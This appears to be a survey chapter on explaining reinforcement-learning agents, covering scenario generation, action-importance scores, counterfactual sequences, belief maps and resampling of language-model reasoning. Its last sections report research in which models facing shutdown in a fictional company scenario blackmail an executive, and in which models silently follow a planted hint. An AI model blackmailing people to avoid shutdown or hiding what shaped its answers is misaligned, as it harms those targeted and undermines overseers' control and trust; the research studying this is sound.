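Saulières and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a standard gridworld with holes, and on a task where four drones spread out over windy terrain while avoiding trees and each other. They compared each scenario with 10,000 random runs of the same policy from the same state. The favourable score is the share of random runs that did no better than the favourable scenario, and the hostile score is the share that did no worse than the hostile one. Both are ideally 1. The last column gives the difference between the probable scenario and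 the average random run, ideally 0.

| Task | Starting states | Favourable | Hostile | Probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.211 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 20 | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.080 |
| Four drones | 30 | 0.919 | 0.936 | 0.034 |

The lower scores on the larger lake came mainly from starting states in an area the agent had rarely visited. The trained environments also had little data from that area, so the explanations are least reliable in unusual states, which a developer may especially need explained.

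The drones are a more relevant test than Frozen Lake, where scenarios lasted five steps with three possible outcomes each. That gives at most 243 paths, few enough to check them all. The outcomes were equally likely, so the choice of "most probable" scenario was arbitrary. The drone scenarios, with four drones, four wind directions and six steps, can have up to $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations. But 10,000 random runs will usually miss a disaster that happens once in a million, so a perfect score for the hostile scenario doesn't prove that it is the worst possible.

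On a third lake, designed so that a good policy could avoid every hole, the hostile environment learned nothing because it could never make the agent fall. Saulières and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the policy is good. This evidence is convincing on a map where anyone can check the route, but on a harder task the hostile environment might also learn nothing because it was badly trained.

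The scenarios were kept short so that people could follow them. *Predictive Explanations for and by Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, Cooper and de Saint-Cyr, 2024) adds an algorithm that picks out the best summary of a longer scenario.

### Which past action mattered

After a failure, the user knows what happened and wants to know which action was responsible. *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2023) introduces history explanations based on predicates, or HXP. A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a state, such as "the agent is in a hole" or "the drone has a clear view". The user supplies a recorded run and a predicate, and HXP scores the importance of every action in the run.

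The score compares the agent's action $a$ in state $s$ with the alternatives:

$$\text{imp}_d(s,a) = u_d(s,a) - \underset{a' \neq a}{\text{avg}}\; u_d(s,a')$$

$u_d(s,a)$ is the probability that the predicate $d$ holds at the end if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy for $k$ steps. By default, $k$ is the length of the recorded run. A score of 1 means the action guarantees that $d$ holds and every alternative prevents it, and −1 means the reverse.

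In the nine-cell gridworld, one policy crosses the ice. The agent goes up from C1, right from B1 and right again on the ice, where it slips into the hole. If the agent is ever in A1, it goes right along the safe top row. The predicate is "in the hole", and $k$ is 3.

| Action | Chance of the hole | Average for the alternatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up in C1 | 0.20 | 0.47 | −0.27 |
| Right in B1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
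| Right on the ice | 0.20 | 0.52 | −0.32 |

HXP correctly picks out the step onto the ice. The last action, during which the agent fell, has a negative score because going right was one of the two safest remaining moves. Going down leads straight into the hole, and after going left the agent would have to cross the ice again. But going right in B1 has a surprisingly low score for the decision that exposed the agent to the danger, because only one of the three alternatives avoids the risk. If the agent went left or down instead, its policy would take it back to the ice. The same tendency to return to the usual path also weakens comparisons based on a single changed action.

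A high score also doesn't mean that the action caused the outcome in the recorded run, because HXP measures how much an action raised the probability of an outcome. In a Frozen Lake example, the agent's second action was to go left beside a hole, which gave it at least a 60% chance of falling in. This action had the highest score for the hole predicate, 0.315, even though the agent happened to slip past that hole.

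The results can still be informative when the return is not. In the drone task, one drone's first action scored −0.339 for reaching the maximum reward because it moved the drone closer to another, and its second scored 0.475 because it moved the drone away. The user could also analyse the same run with a different predicate, such as whether all the drones ended up in separate regions.

Calculating the scores exactly means counting all the ways a run could continue, which is at least as hard as finding one scenario. To save time, Saulières and colleagues consider every possible transition in the early steps but only the most likely one in the last few. Applying this shortcut to the last four steps cut the average computation time for a five-action run from about 28 seconds to 0.8 in the drone task, and from 21.5 seconds to 0.3 in the board game Connect4.

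They measured the loss of accuracy with a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the averages were all above 0.91. But this score can be high even when the approximation is poor. In one of their Connect4 examples, the exact method ranks the agent's last action as the most important for its defeat, while the fastest approximation ranks the one before it higher, yet the similarity is 0.92. A list of five zeros, which would be useless to the user, would also score 0.92, because the scale allows for differences far larger than occur in practice. A better measure is how often the exact and approximate methods agreed on the most important action. Averaged over all the approximations, they agreed in 87% of runs in Frozen Lake, 87% to 89% with the drones and 76% in Connect4.

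### Working backwards through a long run

Approximation gets worse as runs get longer. In Connect4, the opponent has up to seven replies to each move, so 12 moves can lead to almost 14 billion continuations, while four moves lead to at most 2,401. *Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) therefore divides the problem into short pieces and works back from the end of the run.

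The Backward-HXP method first finds the most important action in the last part of the run. It then turns the situation in which the agent took that action into a new condition and looks for the earlier action that did most to bring that condition about. The paper's example starts with the condition "Bob is not hungry". If eating mattered most among Bob's last few actions, the new condition might be that he has food at home, and the most important earlier action might be going shopping.

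On runs of 12 actions, Backward-HXP took about 2 seconds in Frozen Lake, 10 in Connect4 and 13 in the drone task. It produces a chain of actions and intermediate conditions, which explains more than a ranking with separate scores for shopping and eating.

The chain can become misleading as it grows. A new condition may be so specific that it describes little more than the agent's exact state. The user then learns how the agent reached one board position instead of why it lost. The causal connection also weakens with each link. Suppose shopping raises the chance of having food by 0.5, having food raises the chance of eating by 0.5, and eating raises the chance of being full by 0.5. If there is no other connection between them, shopping raises the chance of being full by only 0.125. An action can be the most important for its own link and still have little effect on the outcome the user asked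 about.

### A similar sequence that avoids the failure

HXP identifies an action but doesn't recommend an alternative. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) look for a sequence of actions that would have prevented the failure. They contrast this with explanations that only change the state, such as telling a user that a car would not have crashed in the left lane. That is little help if another vehicle was blocking the lane. A sequence of actions shows how the agent could have reached the safer position.

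ACTER takes the last few actions before a failure and searches for alternatives with an evolutionary algorithm. It judges them by five properties:

- Validity requires the alternative to avoid the failure under the same chance events as the original run, such as the same weather or the same behaviour from other drivers.
- Proximity measures how far the new actions are from the old ones.
- Sparsity measures how many actions have changed.
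- Stochastic uncertainty, despite its name, is the probability that the alternative also avoids the failure under other chance events, so higher is better.
- Recency favours changes shortly before the failure, since people tend to imagine undoing the latest events first.

Validity is required, but the other four can conflict, so the algorithm, NSGA-II, keeps every alternative that no other candidate beats on all four. If changing one action avoids a crash in 70% of simulations and changing two avoids it in 90%, the algorithm keeps both and the user can choose.

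The printed formula for recency gives every change the same weight regardless of when it occurs. It needs a factor for the number of steps before the failure. The program evidently includes one, because the published scores differ between methods that each change exactly one action.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 motorway crashes and on 62 runs in which a simulated tomato plant died. They compared it with five methods, including HIGHLIGHTS, that pick out one important action, and they tried random replacements for that action.

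| | ACTER | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with an alternative | 89% | 15–53% |
| Dead plants with an alternative | 100% | 0–92% |
| Probability of avoiding a crash under other conditions | 0.85 | 0.61–0.76 |
| Alternatives per crash | 2.36 | 1.23–1.72 |

ACTER had an advantage because it could change several actions while the others could change only one. On average it changed about 1.5 of the five actions before a crash and about four of the ten before a plant died. The other 11% of crashes may have been unavoidable, or the search may have missed a solution. The car has five possible actions, so there are only 3,125 sequences of five, and trying them all would have shown which explanation was right.

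The farm results are harder to interpret. Gajcin and Dusparic write that ACTER's alternatives were the most robust in both tasks, but in the farm every method that found any alternatives scored 0.0 for robustness. If those scores are right, none of the rescued plants would have survived in different weather. Yet many plants died only because the agent didn't harvest them in time, and harvesting earlier should work in more than one kind of weather. Either the scores contain an error or the alternatives were much more fragile than they appear.

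ACTER can also count a failure as avoided when it has only been delayed, because it checks for failure only at the end of the sequence. In the gridworld run that ended in the hole, the agent could have pushed left against the edge in B1 instead of going right, then moved onto the ice, where it would be unharmed after three moves. It could also have gone up in B1 and been safely on the detour after three moves. Both alternatives change only the second action, and neither can end in the hole within three moves, so ACTER would give them identical scores. But in the first, the agent still has to leave the ice, with a 20% chance of falling. Simulating a few more steps would reveal the difference.

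### Small changes to continuous actions

Doses and engine thrusts can vary by any amount, so there is no list of alternatives to try. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, train a second policy that earns a higher return than the recorded run while staying close to its actions. They measure the distance between the two sequences as

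$$D = \sum_{i} \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

where $a_i$ is the original action, $a'_i$ is the new one, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The new policy learns to maximise $G(\tau') - \lambda D$, its own return minus a penalty for deviating, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the penalty.

In the main example, an agent controls a diabetic patient's insulin for an hour and earns a return of 12.8 for keeping blood sugar near its target range. An alternative series of doses, at a distance of 1.13 from the original, earns 13.7. It also obeys a rule that the patient must receive 0.03 units whenever blood sugar is below 100 mg/dL. To enforce such rules, the program chooses the action in the restricted states and lets the new policy choose only in the others.

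Because the distance is relative, the method tends to avoid acting where the original agent did nothing. With $\delta$ = 0.01, raising a dose from 0.30 to 0.33 units adds about 0.1 to the distance, while raising it from zero to 0.03 adds 3. A doctor might consider both changes equally small, or might think the missed dose was exactly what needed correcting.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on the insulin task and on a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust. They counted a success if at least one of ten attempts beat the recorded run. In LunarLander with a single level of gravity, the new policy succeeded for 81% of the recorded segments. Running the original policy again succeeded for 61%, so a new policy wasn't needed for much of the apparent improvement. Forcing the engines off whenever the lander had little sideways speed reduced the success rate to 31%.

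These figures leave some doubt about how much the counterfactuals explain. The original lander had trained for only 3,000 steps, so it had plenty of room for improvement, and each test set contained only 12 segments. The method also doesn't repeat the chance events of the recorded run. If each attempt had an even chance of beating the original through luck alone, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. The comparison with rerunning the original policy is therefore essential, and a patient's better hour might be partly due to luck as well as to the new doses.

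In AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), Dong also acknowledges that the penalty for deviating comes only at the end of a segment, which may give the new policy too little guidance about individual actions in long tasks.

### What stays fixed

These methods can give different answers about the same failure because they hold different things constant.

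| Method | Policy | Actions | Chance events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three scenarios | unchanged | chosen by the policy | best, worst or most likely |
| HXP | unchanged | one replaced, then chosen by the policy | averaged over all possibilities |
| ACTER | set aside | replaced by a fixed sequence | repeated for validity, varied for robustness |
| Dong and colleagues | replaced | chosen by the new policy, close to the original | drawn again |

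The treatment of chance makes the biggest difference. When the agent slips on the ice in the gridworld, its return is −10, and the detour would have earned 1.81. With the slip held fixed, crossing the ice therefore lowered the return by 11.81. Averaged over all possible slips, the icy route earns 1.66, only 0.15 less than the detour, and this smaller difference measures the decision rather than the accident. With a discount factor of 0.8, the icy route is better on average, even though the detour would still have been better on the occasion when the agent slipped, so a developer who changed the policy after every such accident would make it worse.

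Chance events such as gusts of wind can be repeated in a simulator but not in the real world, so recent work on world models tries to infer them from what happened. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains such models to predict what another action would have led to under the same randomness, so that an agent can learn from its actions without mistaking luck for skill. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat that drifts off course, where the task is to work out which heading would have reached the mooring in the same current. Across the paper's tests, a planner that used the observed outcome found a successful action in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that knew the true dynamics but not the outcome.

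*WhatIf* (2026) applies the idea to robots' failed attempts. It infers the physical conditions of each attempt and calculates how much better the best alternative action would have done. If the difference is zero, no action could have prevented the failure. In the gridworld, this would be true of an agent that started on the ice and slipped at once, since it would have slid into the hole whichever way it tried to go.

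## What the agent expected and what actually follows

Rollouts, scenarios and counterfactuals show what a policy leads to, but the agent chose its actions by comparing learned values. Each value compresses many possible futures into one number, and those futures may be unrealistic. A developer can therefore ask both what will happen if the policy keeps running and what future the agent's values represented when it acted. If the values are accurate, the two questions have the same answer. "Expected" and "believed" are shorthand here for whatever outcomes went into a learned value.

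### A blackjack player that sticks too early

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) uses agents that play blackjack to show how the outcomes an agent expects can differ from those that actually follow. In blackjack, a player draws cards to get as close as possible to 21, but goes bust and loses at once if the total exceeds 21. The player can stick, or stop drawing, at any time, and then the dealer draws. An agent trained on little data sticks early because it overestimates the risk of going bust.

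This can easily happen by chance. Suppose the agent holds 13 without an ace, and every card value is equally likely. Five of the 13 values would take it over 21, so the risk of going bust is 38%. If the agent draws on 13 only four times in training, it has a 16% chance of going bust at least three times, in which case it would estimate the risk at 75% or more. It would then prefer to stick, so it would rarely draw on 13 again and might never discover the mistake.

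Running the finished agent from a hand of 13 shows it sticking and the dealer playing out the hand. Forcing it to draw in repeated runs shows that it goes bust 38% of the time. Both results are accurate, but neither includes the agent's 75% estimate, which explains its choice. A developer who saw only these runs might conclude that the rewards make the agent too cautious and change them, when the agent needs more practice with such hands instead.

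### Why Q-values are not enough

Yau and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that nobody can recover an agent's expectations after ordinary training. The proof uses a small chain of decisions in which two actions have the same value. For example, suppose an agent moves from a start to a fork, where an upper and a lower road each end in a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both actions at the fork have a Q-value of 1, and the move from the start has a Q-value of 0.9.

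Two agents can have identical Q-tables even if one always takes the upper road and the other always takes the lower one. A method that receives only the table must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. The value of 0.9 records how much reward the agent expected but not which road it expected to take.

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), Yau and colleagues word the theorem as if it applied to any Markov decision process. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the proof gives a single counterexample, which shows only that recovery is not always possible. The objection is correct, because the counterexample rules out a method that works for every task but not one that works for a particular task.

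The nine-cell gridworld is partly such a task. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the equation that links a Q-value to the value of the next state. If the action's effect is certain and the developer knows the reward and the discount factor, then

$$V(s') = \frac{Q(s,a) - r(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Going up in B1 has a Q-value of 3.12 and a reward of −1, so the next cell must have a value of 4.58, which only A1 has. Repeating the calculation from A1 recovers the rest of the detour, without a simulator or any record of training.

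The calculation works only if the cells' values are accurate and far enough apart to distinguish one cell from another. The ice has a value of 4.40, only 0.18 less than A1's. If the agent's estimate for going up were 3.03 instead of 3.12, the closest match would be the ice, and the explanation would confuse the two routes that the developer wants to compare. Actions with random outcomes cause a bigger problem. Going right on the ice has a Q-value of 4.40, which averages over two outcomes, reaching B3 and falling into the hole. From this average, the formula calculates a value of 6.00 for the next cell. The closest match is A2, which the agent can't reach by going right on the ice.

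In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) work out when, in general, a model of the world can be recovered from an agent's values. Their method, P-learning, keeps the values fixed and adjusts the model until the values would be correct in it, whereas Q-learning adjusts the values to fit the world. If the values contain errors, the model describes the world those values imply.

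In a finite, deterministic task, values for a single goal are provably enough to recover the environment, provided that those values distinguish every state from the others. When outcomes are random, the guarantee requires at least as many goals as states, though fewer were enough in practice. In a grid of four rooms, P-learning recovered the environment almost perfectly from one goal when moves were deterministic, from four when wind sometimes moved the agent, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported at random.

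The blackjack agent has only one goal and every draw is random, so its Q-values are consistent with many more expectations about what will happen. Suppose that a loss gives a reward of −1, a win gives +1, and drawing on 13 has a Q-value of −0.6. This value fits a 75% risk of going bust with an average result of +0.6 after a safe draw. It also fits the true risk of 38% with an average result of −0.35 after a safe draw. An agent that overestimates the risk of going bust and one that expects to draw low cards could therefore have the same Q-value.

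Knowing the true transitions doesn't resolve this. Together with the policy, they form a matrix $P_\pi$ of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula for the discounted number of visits that the policy will make to each state, known as the successor representation:

$$\Psi^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$$

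This gives the visits that will actually follow. For the blackjack agent, the same transitions give the true risk of going bust, 38%, and a corrected Q-value. Comparing that value with the stored one shows that the agent made a mistake, but not whether it misjudged that risk or its prospects after a safe draw.

The theorem also doesn't affect simulation, which runs the policy in its environment without decoding the Q-values. The methods that compare foils, vary starting states or search for bad luck can all still be used after training. The reviewer who questioned the proof therefore asked what an agent's expectations add to simulating it, "which is a pretty easy thing to do".

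They add something only when the agent's estimates differ from reality. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews criticised the paper for not stating clearly at the start that it assumes they do, and asked for experiments showing that this assumption holds in the real world. The CoinRun agent provides some evidence for it from a more complex game, since its value estimates peaked just before the wall wherever the coin was.

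### Recording expectations during training

Yau and colleagues propose collecting the missing information while the agent learns. For each state and action, the agent keeps a belief map $H(s,a)$, which contains the discounted number of times it expects to visit every state and take each action there. After each step, the program updates the map:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a') - H(s,a)\right]$$

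The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 for the present state and action and zeros elsewhere, and $a'$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Q-learning updates its values in the same way, with the reward in place of $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results should therefore give the Q-value:

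$$\sum_{x,u} H(s,a)[x,u]\; R(x,u) = Q(s,a)$$

The last two moves of the gridworld detour show that this works. From A3 the agent goes down to B3, for a reward of −1, and then down into the goal, for +10. In this example, all values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the program updates A3 before B3 in each run. The table tracks the map and the Q-value for going down in A3.

| After run | Visits to A3 | Visits to B3 | Visits × rewards | Q-value |
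|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.000 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.225 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.450 | 3.625 | 3.625 |
| many | 1.000 | 0.900 | 8.000 | 8.000 |

The last two columns agree after every run, even while the Q-value is still far from 8, because both start at zero and receive the same update. If the Q-values started at 5, part of each early estimate would come from that initial number, and the map could not account for it. Agreement also requires a fixed reward for each state and action. On the ice, going right can earn −1 or −10, so the map would also have to record where the agent lands.

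Some entries are hard to interpret even when the map agrees with the Q-value. After two runs, the map's entry for B3 is 0.225 visits, although going down from A3 always leads there and the correct number is 0.9. The entry is low because the agent has had little practice, not because it expects to go somewhere else. For the undertrained blackjack player, a developer would have to distinguish a real overestimate of the risk from entries that have barely moved from zero.

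Belief maps also take up a lot of memory. A taxi task with 500 states and six actions has 3,000 state-action pairs, and each pair needs a map with 3,000 entries, so the maps contain nine million numbers in total. For larger tasks, a neural network can estimate the maps, but the guarantee no longer holds. The networks' estimates of the maps and the Q-values don't start at zero, and each update also changes their estimates for other states. Their errors can differ, so a plausible map may not add up to the value that determined the action.

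A finished policy doesn't contain the information needed to build its belief maps, but a complete log of its training would. Irfan and colleagues kept such a log for their driving agent, so a developer could replay the training updates and calculate the maps afterwards.

### When the agent expects its rewards

Instead of recording where the agent expects to go, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, record when it expects each reward. In their example, a drone can go down to collect four coins worth one point each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth four. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 and 3.26. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, splits these totals into steps:

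| Route | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner, which the two totals would not reveal.

The agent's network needs one output for the expected reward at each of the next several steps, and one more for all the reward after that. Each output learns from the one before it, since a reward five steps away now should be four steps away after the next move. The agent adds up the outputs to get its Q-value and choose an action, so the explanation always matches the value, even in a deep network. The individual outputs can still be wrong. When Towers and colleagues trained a network only on the total, it did not learn the correct reward for each step.

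An ordinary network stores only the total, so the method can't be applied directly to a finished agent. Towers and colleagues instead used existing Atari agents as teachers for new ones. Each student trained for one million steps on recorded play and another four million in the game, which took about seven hours on one graphics processor. In one set of runs, the students averaged 2,756 points in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 2,433 for the teacher, and also scored slightly higher in Breakout and Space Invaders. Retraining didn't harm performance in these games, but the 13% higher score in Ms. Pac-Man suggests that the student doesn't play exactly like its teacher. The student's expectations explain its own play, and they explain the teacher's only to the extent that the two play alike.

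In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brought a reward sooner than doing nothing did, but after that the expected rewards were the same. The agent that waited would probably fire a moment later, much as the agents in COViz returned to their usual path after a single different action.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) leave the finished policy unchanged and train separate predictors on new data. Each predictor estimates the probability of an event, such as refuelling, at every future step. The data can come from an agent that explores freely, so the predictors can also cover actions the policy would not choose.

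One test used a taxi that can run out of fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. Starting with ten units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger after four or five steps and deliver them after about ten. With nine units, it would probably refuel first and not pick up the passenger until at least step 18. From this, a developer can infer without watching hundreds of journeys that the policy has learned to refuel when the taxi has fewer than ten units.

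The predictors were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001, but individual predictions could be far off. For actions the policy would not choose, the largest error in the probability of a drop-off averaged 0.44 over ten repetitions. The explanation uses these predictions to compare the policy's action with an alternative. Estimates also started at zero and tended to stay too low, as in the belief map for A3, so Ruggeri and colleagues label the leftover probability "terminated/unknown".

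This method and temporal reward decomposition both split a value into steps, but they explain different things. The new predictors learn what happens when the policy runs, not what the agent expected when it learned the policy. For the blackjack agent, well-trained predictors would show a 38% risk of going bust but not the agent's overestimate.

### Which rewards and which later actions

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, separate an agent's expectations by the source of the reward. Suppose a robot has learned to avoid a staircase, and a user asks why it didn't take the shorter route past it. The Q-values show only that the other route was better. To recover the reason, the researchers train an influence predictor alongside the agent for each source of reward $c$:

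$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

The program then simulates the agent's route and the user's, averages each predictor's output along both, and describes the differences in a sentence, for example that the user's route passes closer to the stairs. The method therefore needs access to the training process and to either a simulator or a world model.

The formula measures how near a source of reward is, not how likely the agent is to reach it. In the gridworld, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the hole's influence averages 8.64 along the detour from B1 and 9.33 along the icy route, so the program would correctly report that going right leads closer to the hole. But the maximum in the formula assumes the agent takes whichever action leads to the hole most directly. If someone replaced the ice with ordinary floor, both averages would stay the same, even though going right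 would then be safe.

In the researchers' own grid, the combined predictors favoured the agent's actual action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong. A second experiment used Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 15 predictors trained by a method that learns from the agent's current behaviour. Over nine runs, the combined predictions differed from the agent's values by an average of only 3.13%.

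In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, the same research group added a model that predicts how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to prefer the action the user asked about. This could show the user how to change the situation, for instance by blocking off the stairs.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Madumal et al., 2020) explains an action by the later action that it makes possible. An agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II has to build barracks before it can train marines, and it needs marines to attack. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. In the paper's study, 30 people explained such agents in their own words and often mentioned future actions.

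The method combines three models. A decision tree imitates the policy and supplies the conditions for an action, such as having few marines. A recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, predicts the later action. A causal graph, specified in advance, links actions to their effects and the agent's goals. An explanation might be that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than the optimal 18, and that training them will enable it to attack and destroy enemy units and buildings.

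Madumal and colleagues trained the tree and the recurrent network on states and actions saved during the agent's training. Unlike belief maps, these models could instead learn from runs of the finished policy. Those runs might be better data, because a training log also contains the choices of earlier, weaker versions of the agent.

The tree predicted 97% of the agent's actions in StarCraft II but only 68% for a two-legged walker. These figures don't show how often the recurrent network predicted the right later action. The claim that one action enables another comes from the causal graph, not from the agent's values. If the agent had learned to train marines for some other reason and then happened to attack, the explanation would still present the attack as the purpose of the training. Madumal and colleagues' explanations therefore describe what usually follows and a plausible reason for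 it, but they can't establish what the agent expected.

### Looking inside the finished network

Theorem 1 concerns what a developer can recover from an agent's values, but a neural network also has internal activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to its output. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines these in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes and trained small classifiers, called linear probes, to predict its future moves from its activations. One set predicted which squares the agent would step onto, and another predicted which direction it would push the boxes.

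Together, the predictions form a map of the agent's planned route. The smaller probes had only 160 parameters, so they are unlikely to have worked out the route by themselves. This method needs access to the finished network's activations but not to its training. A developer could compare the decoded route with what the agent then does, and look for cases where the plan fails because the agent misjudged the puzzle.

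*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) tests a trained agent's value estimates by changing only one detail of a Crafter scene. The researchers conclude that, after enough training, the value network has learned a model of the game. For example, if adding a zombie lowers the estimated value, the network has learned that zombies tend to mean less reward. But the drop alone doesn't show whether the agent expects to lose a fight or to take a longer route around the zombie.

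## Replaying and resampling agents built on language models

Researchers had to decode the Sokoban agent's activations to find out what it was planning, whereas agents built on language models write out much of their planning in words before they act. However, this text may include reasons that had no influence on the action and leave out some that did. Researchers can test what influenced the action by restarting the model from a chosen point, changing something, and comparing what follows.

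Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It samples a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program that checks answers, or another model) scores the result, and training makes highly scored texts more likely.

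Researchers can also treat a unit longer than a token as a single action. Single tokens often mean little by themselves, so studies of reasoning tend to use whole sentences. For an agent with tools, the action may be a tool call, such as running a command or sending an email.

A language model that only writes text is easy to restart from any point. Giving it the text up to that point restores the state exactly, and 100 restarts produce 100 different continuations without a simulator. Once the agent uses tools, the state also includes files, websites and other people, and the text records only what the agent has seen of them.

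### Which sentences change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. From 1,000 maths problems, they chose ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

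One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits.

An older technique interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. By that measure, calculations matter most. But a calculation may follow inevitably from a plan that the model made much earlier, so Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning instead:

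1. They keep the text up to and including the sentence, and sample 100 continuations.
2. They cut the text just before the sentence and sample 100 more, so the model writes something new in its place.
3. From these, they discard any continuation whose new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. They compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

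$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, and $A_{S_i}$ and $A'_{S_i}$ are the final answers with and without the original. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than those containing recalled facts or calculations.

Suppose 80 of 100 continuations succeed with a step and 30 of 100 succeed without it. The difference is 0.50, and its standard error is

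$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} = 0.061$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.62, so the step clearly helps. If success and failure are the only outcomes, the KL divergence is 0.58, but this doesn't show whether the step helps or hurts. A step that lowered the success rate from 70% to 20% would also have a KL divergence of 0.58.

Discarding similar sentences makes the estimate less certain. If only 20 of the continuations without the step began with a different thought, and six of those succeeded, the standard error would rise to 0.11 and the interval would widen to between 0.28 and 0.72. Testing every sentence also produces false positives. If a solution had 144 sentences and none had any effect, about seven would still appear to have an effect at the 95% level.

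Bogdan and colleagues checked their results by blocking the model's attention to one sentence and measuring the effect on later ones. The two measures of influence between sentences were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

### Thoughts that come back

A model often repeats a deleted thought a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resample each time the thought reappears, until it no longer does. They define the thought's resilience as the number of interventions this takes. They measure the thought's importance using only continuations in which it never appears.

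Macar and colleagues applied the method to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant at a company learns that an executive is about to shut it down and discovers compromising information about that executive. Models sometimes respond with blackmail and mention their own survival in their reasoning. They took 20 such responses from each of four models (two versions of Qwen, one of Llama, and DeepSeek's R1) and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

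Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them barely changed the distribution of outcomes (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). If there were only two possible outcomes and half the continuations ended in blackmail, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about three percentage points. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect.

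Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisations, but they acknowledge that written reasoning may not match what happens inside the model. The emails announcing the shutdown also stayed in the prompt throughout. The experiment therefore shows that the models didn't need to write about survival to blackmail someone, but not that the shutdown played no part. Researchers would have to remove the shutdown from the scenario to test that.

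*Thought Branches* also compares ways of editing a model's reasoning. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced when resampled at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten edits can understate a thought's influence because they can read oddly in context and the model may ignore them. Resampling, however, can only test thoughts that the model sometimes expresses.

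An influence on a model's answer can be spread across many sentences of its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each one, they chose a solution that followed the hint without mentioning it, removed the hint from the prompt, and had the model continue from longer and longer openings of that solution. The model reached the hinted answer more often as the opening got longer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many steps, so looking for one decisive sentence would have missed most of its effect.

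### Replaying a security incident

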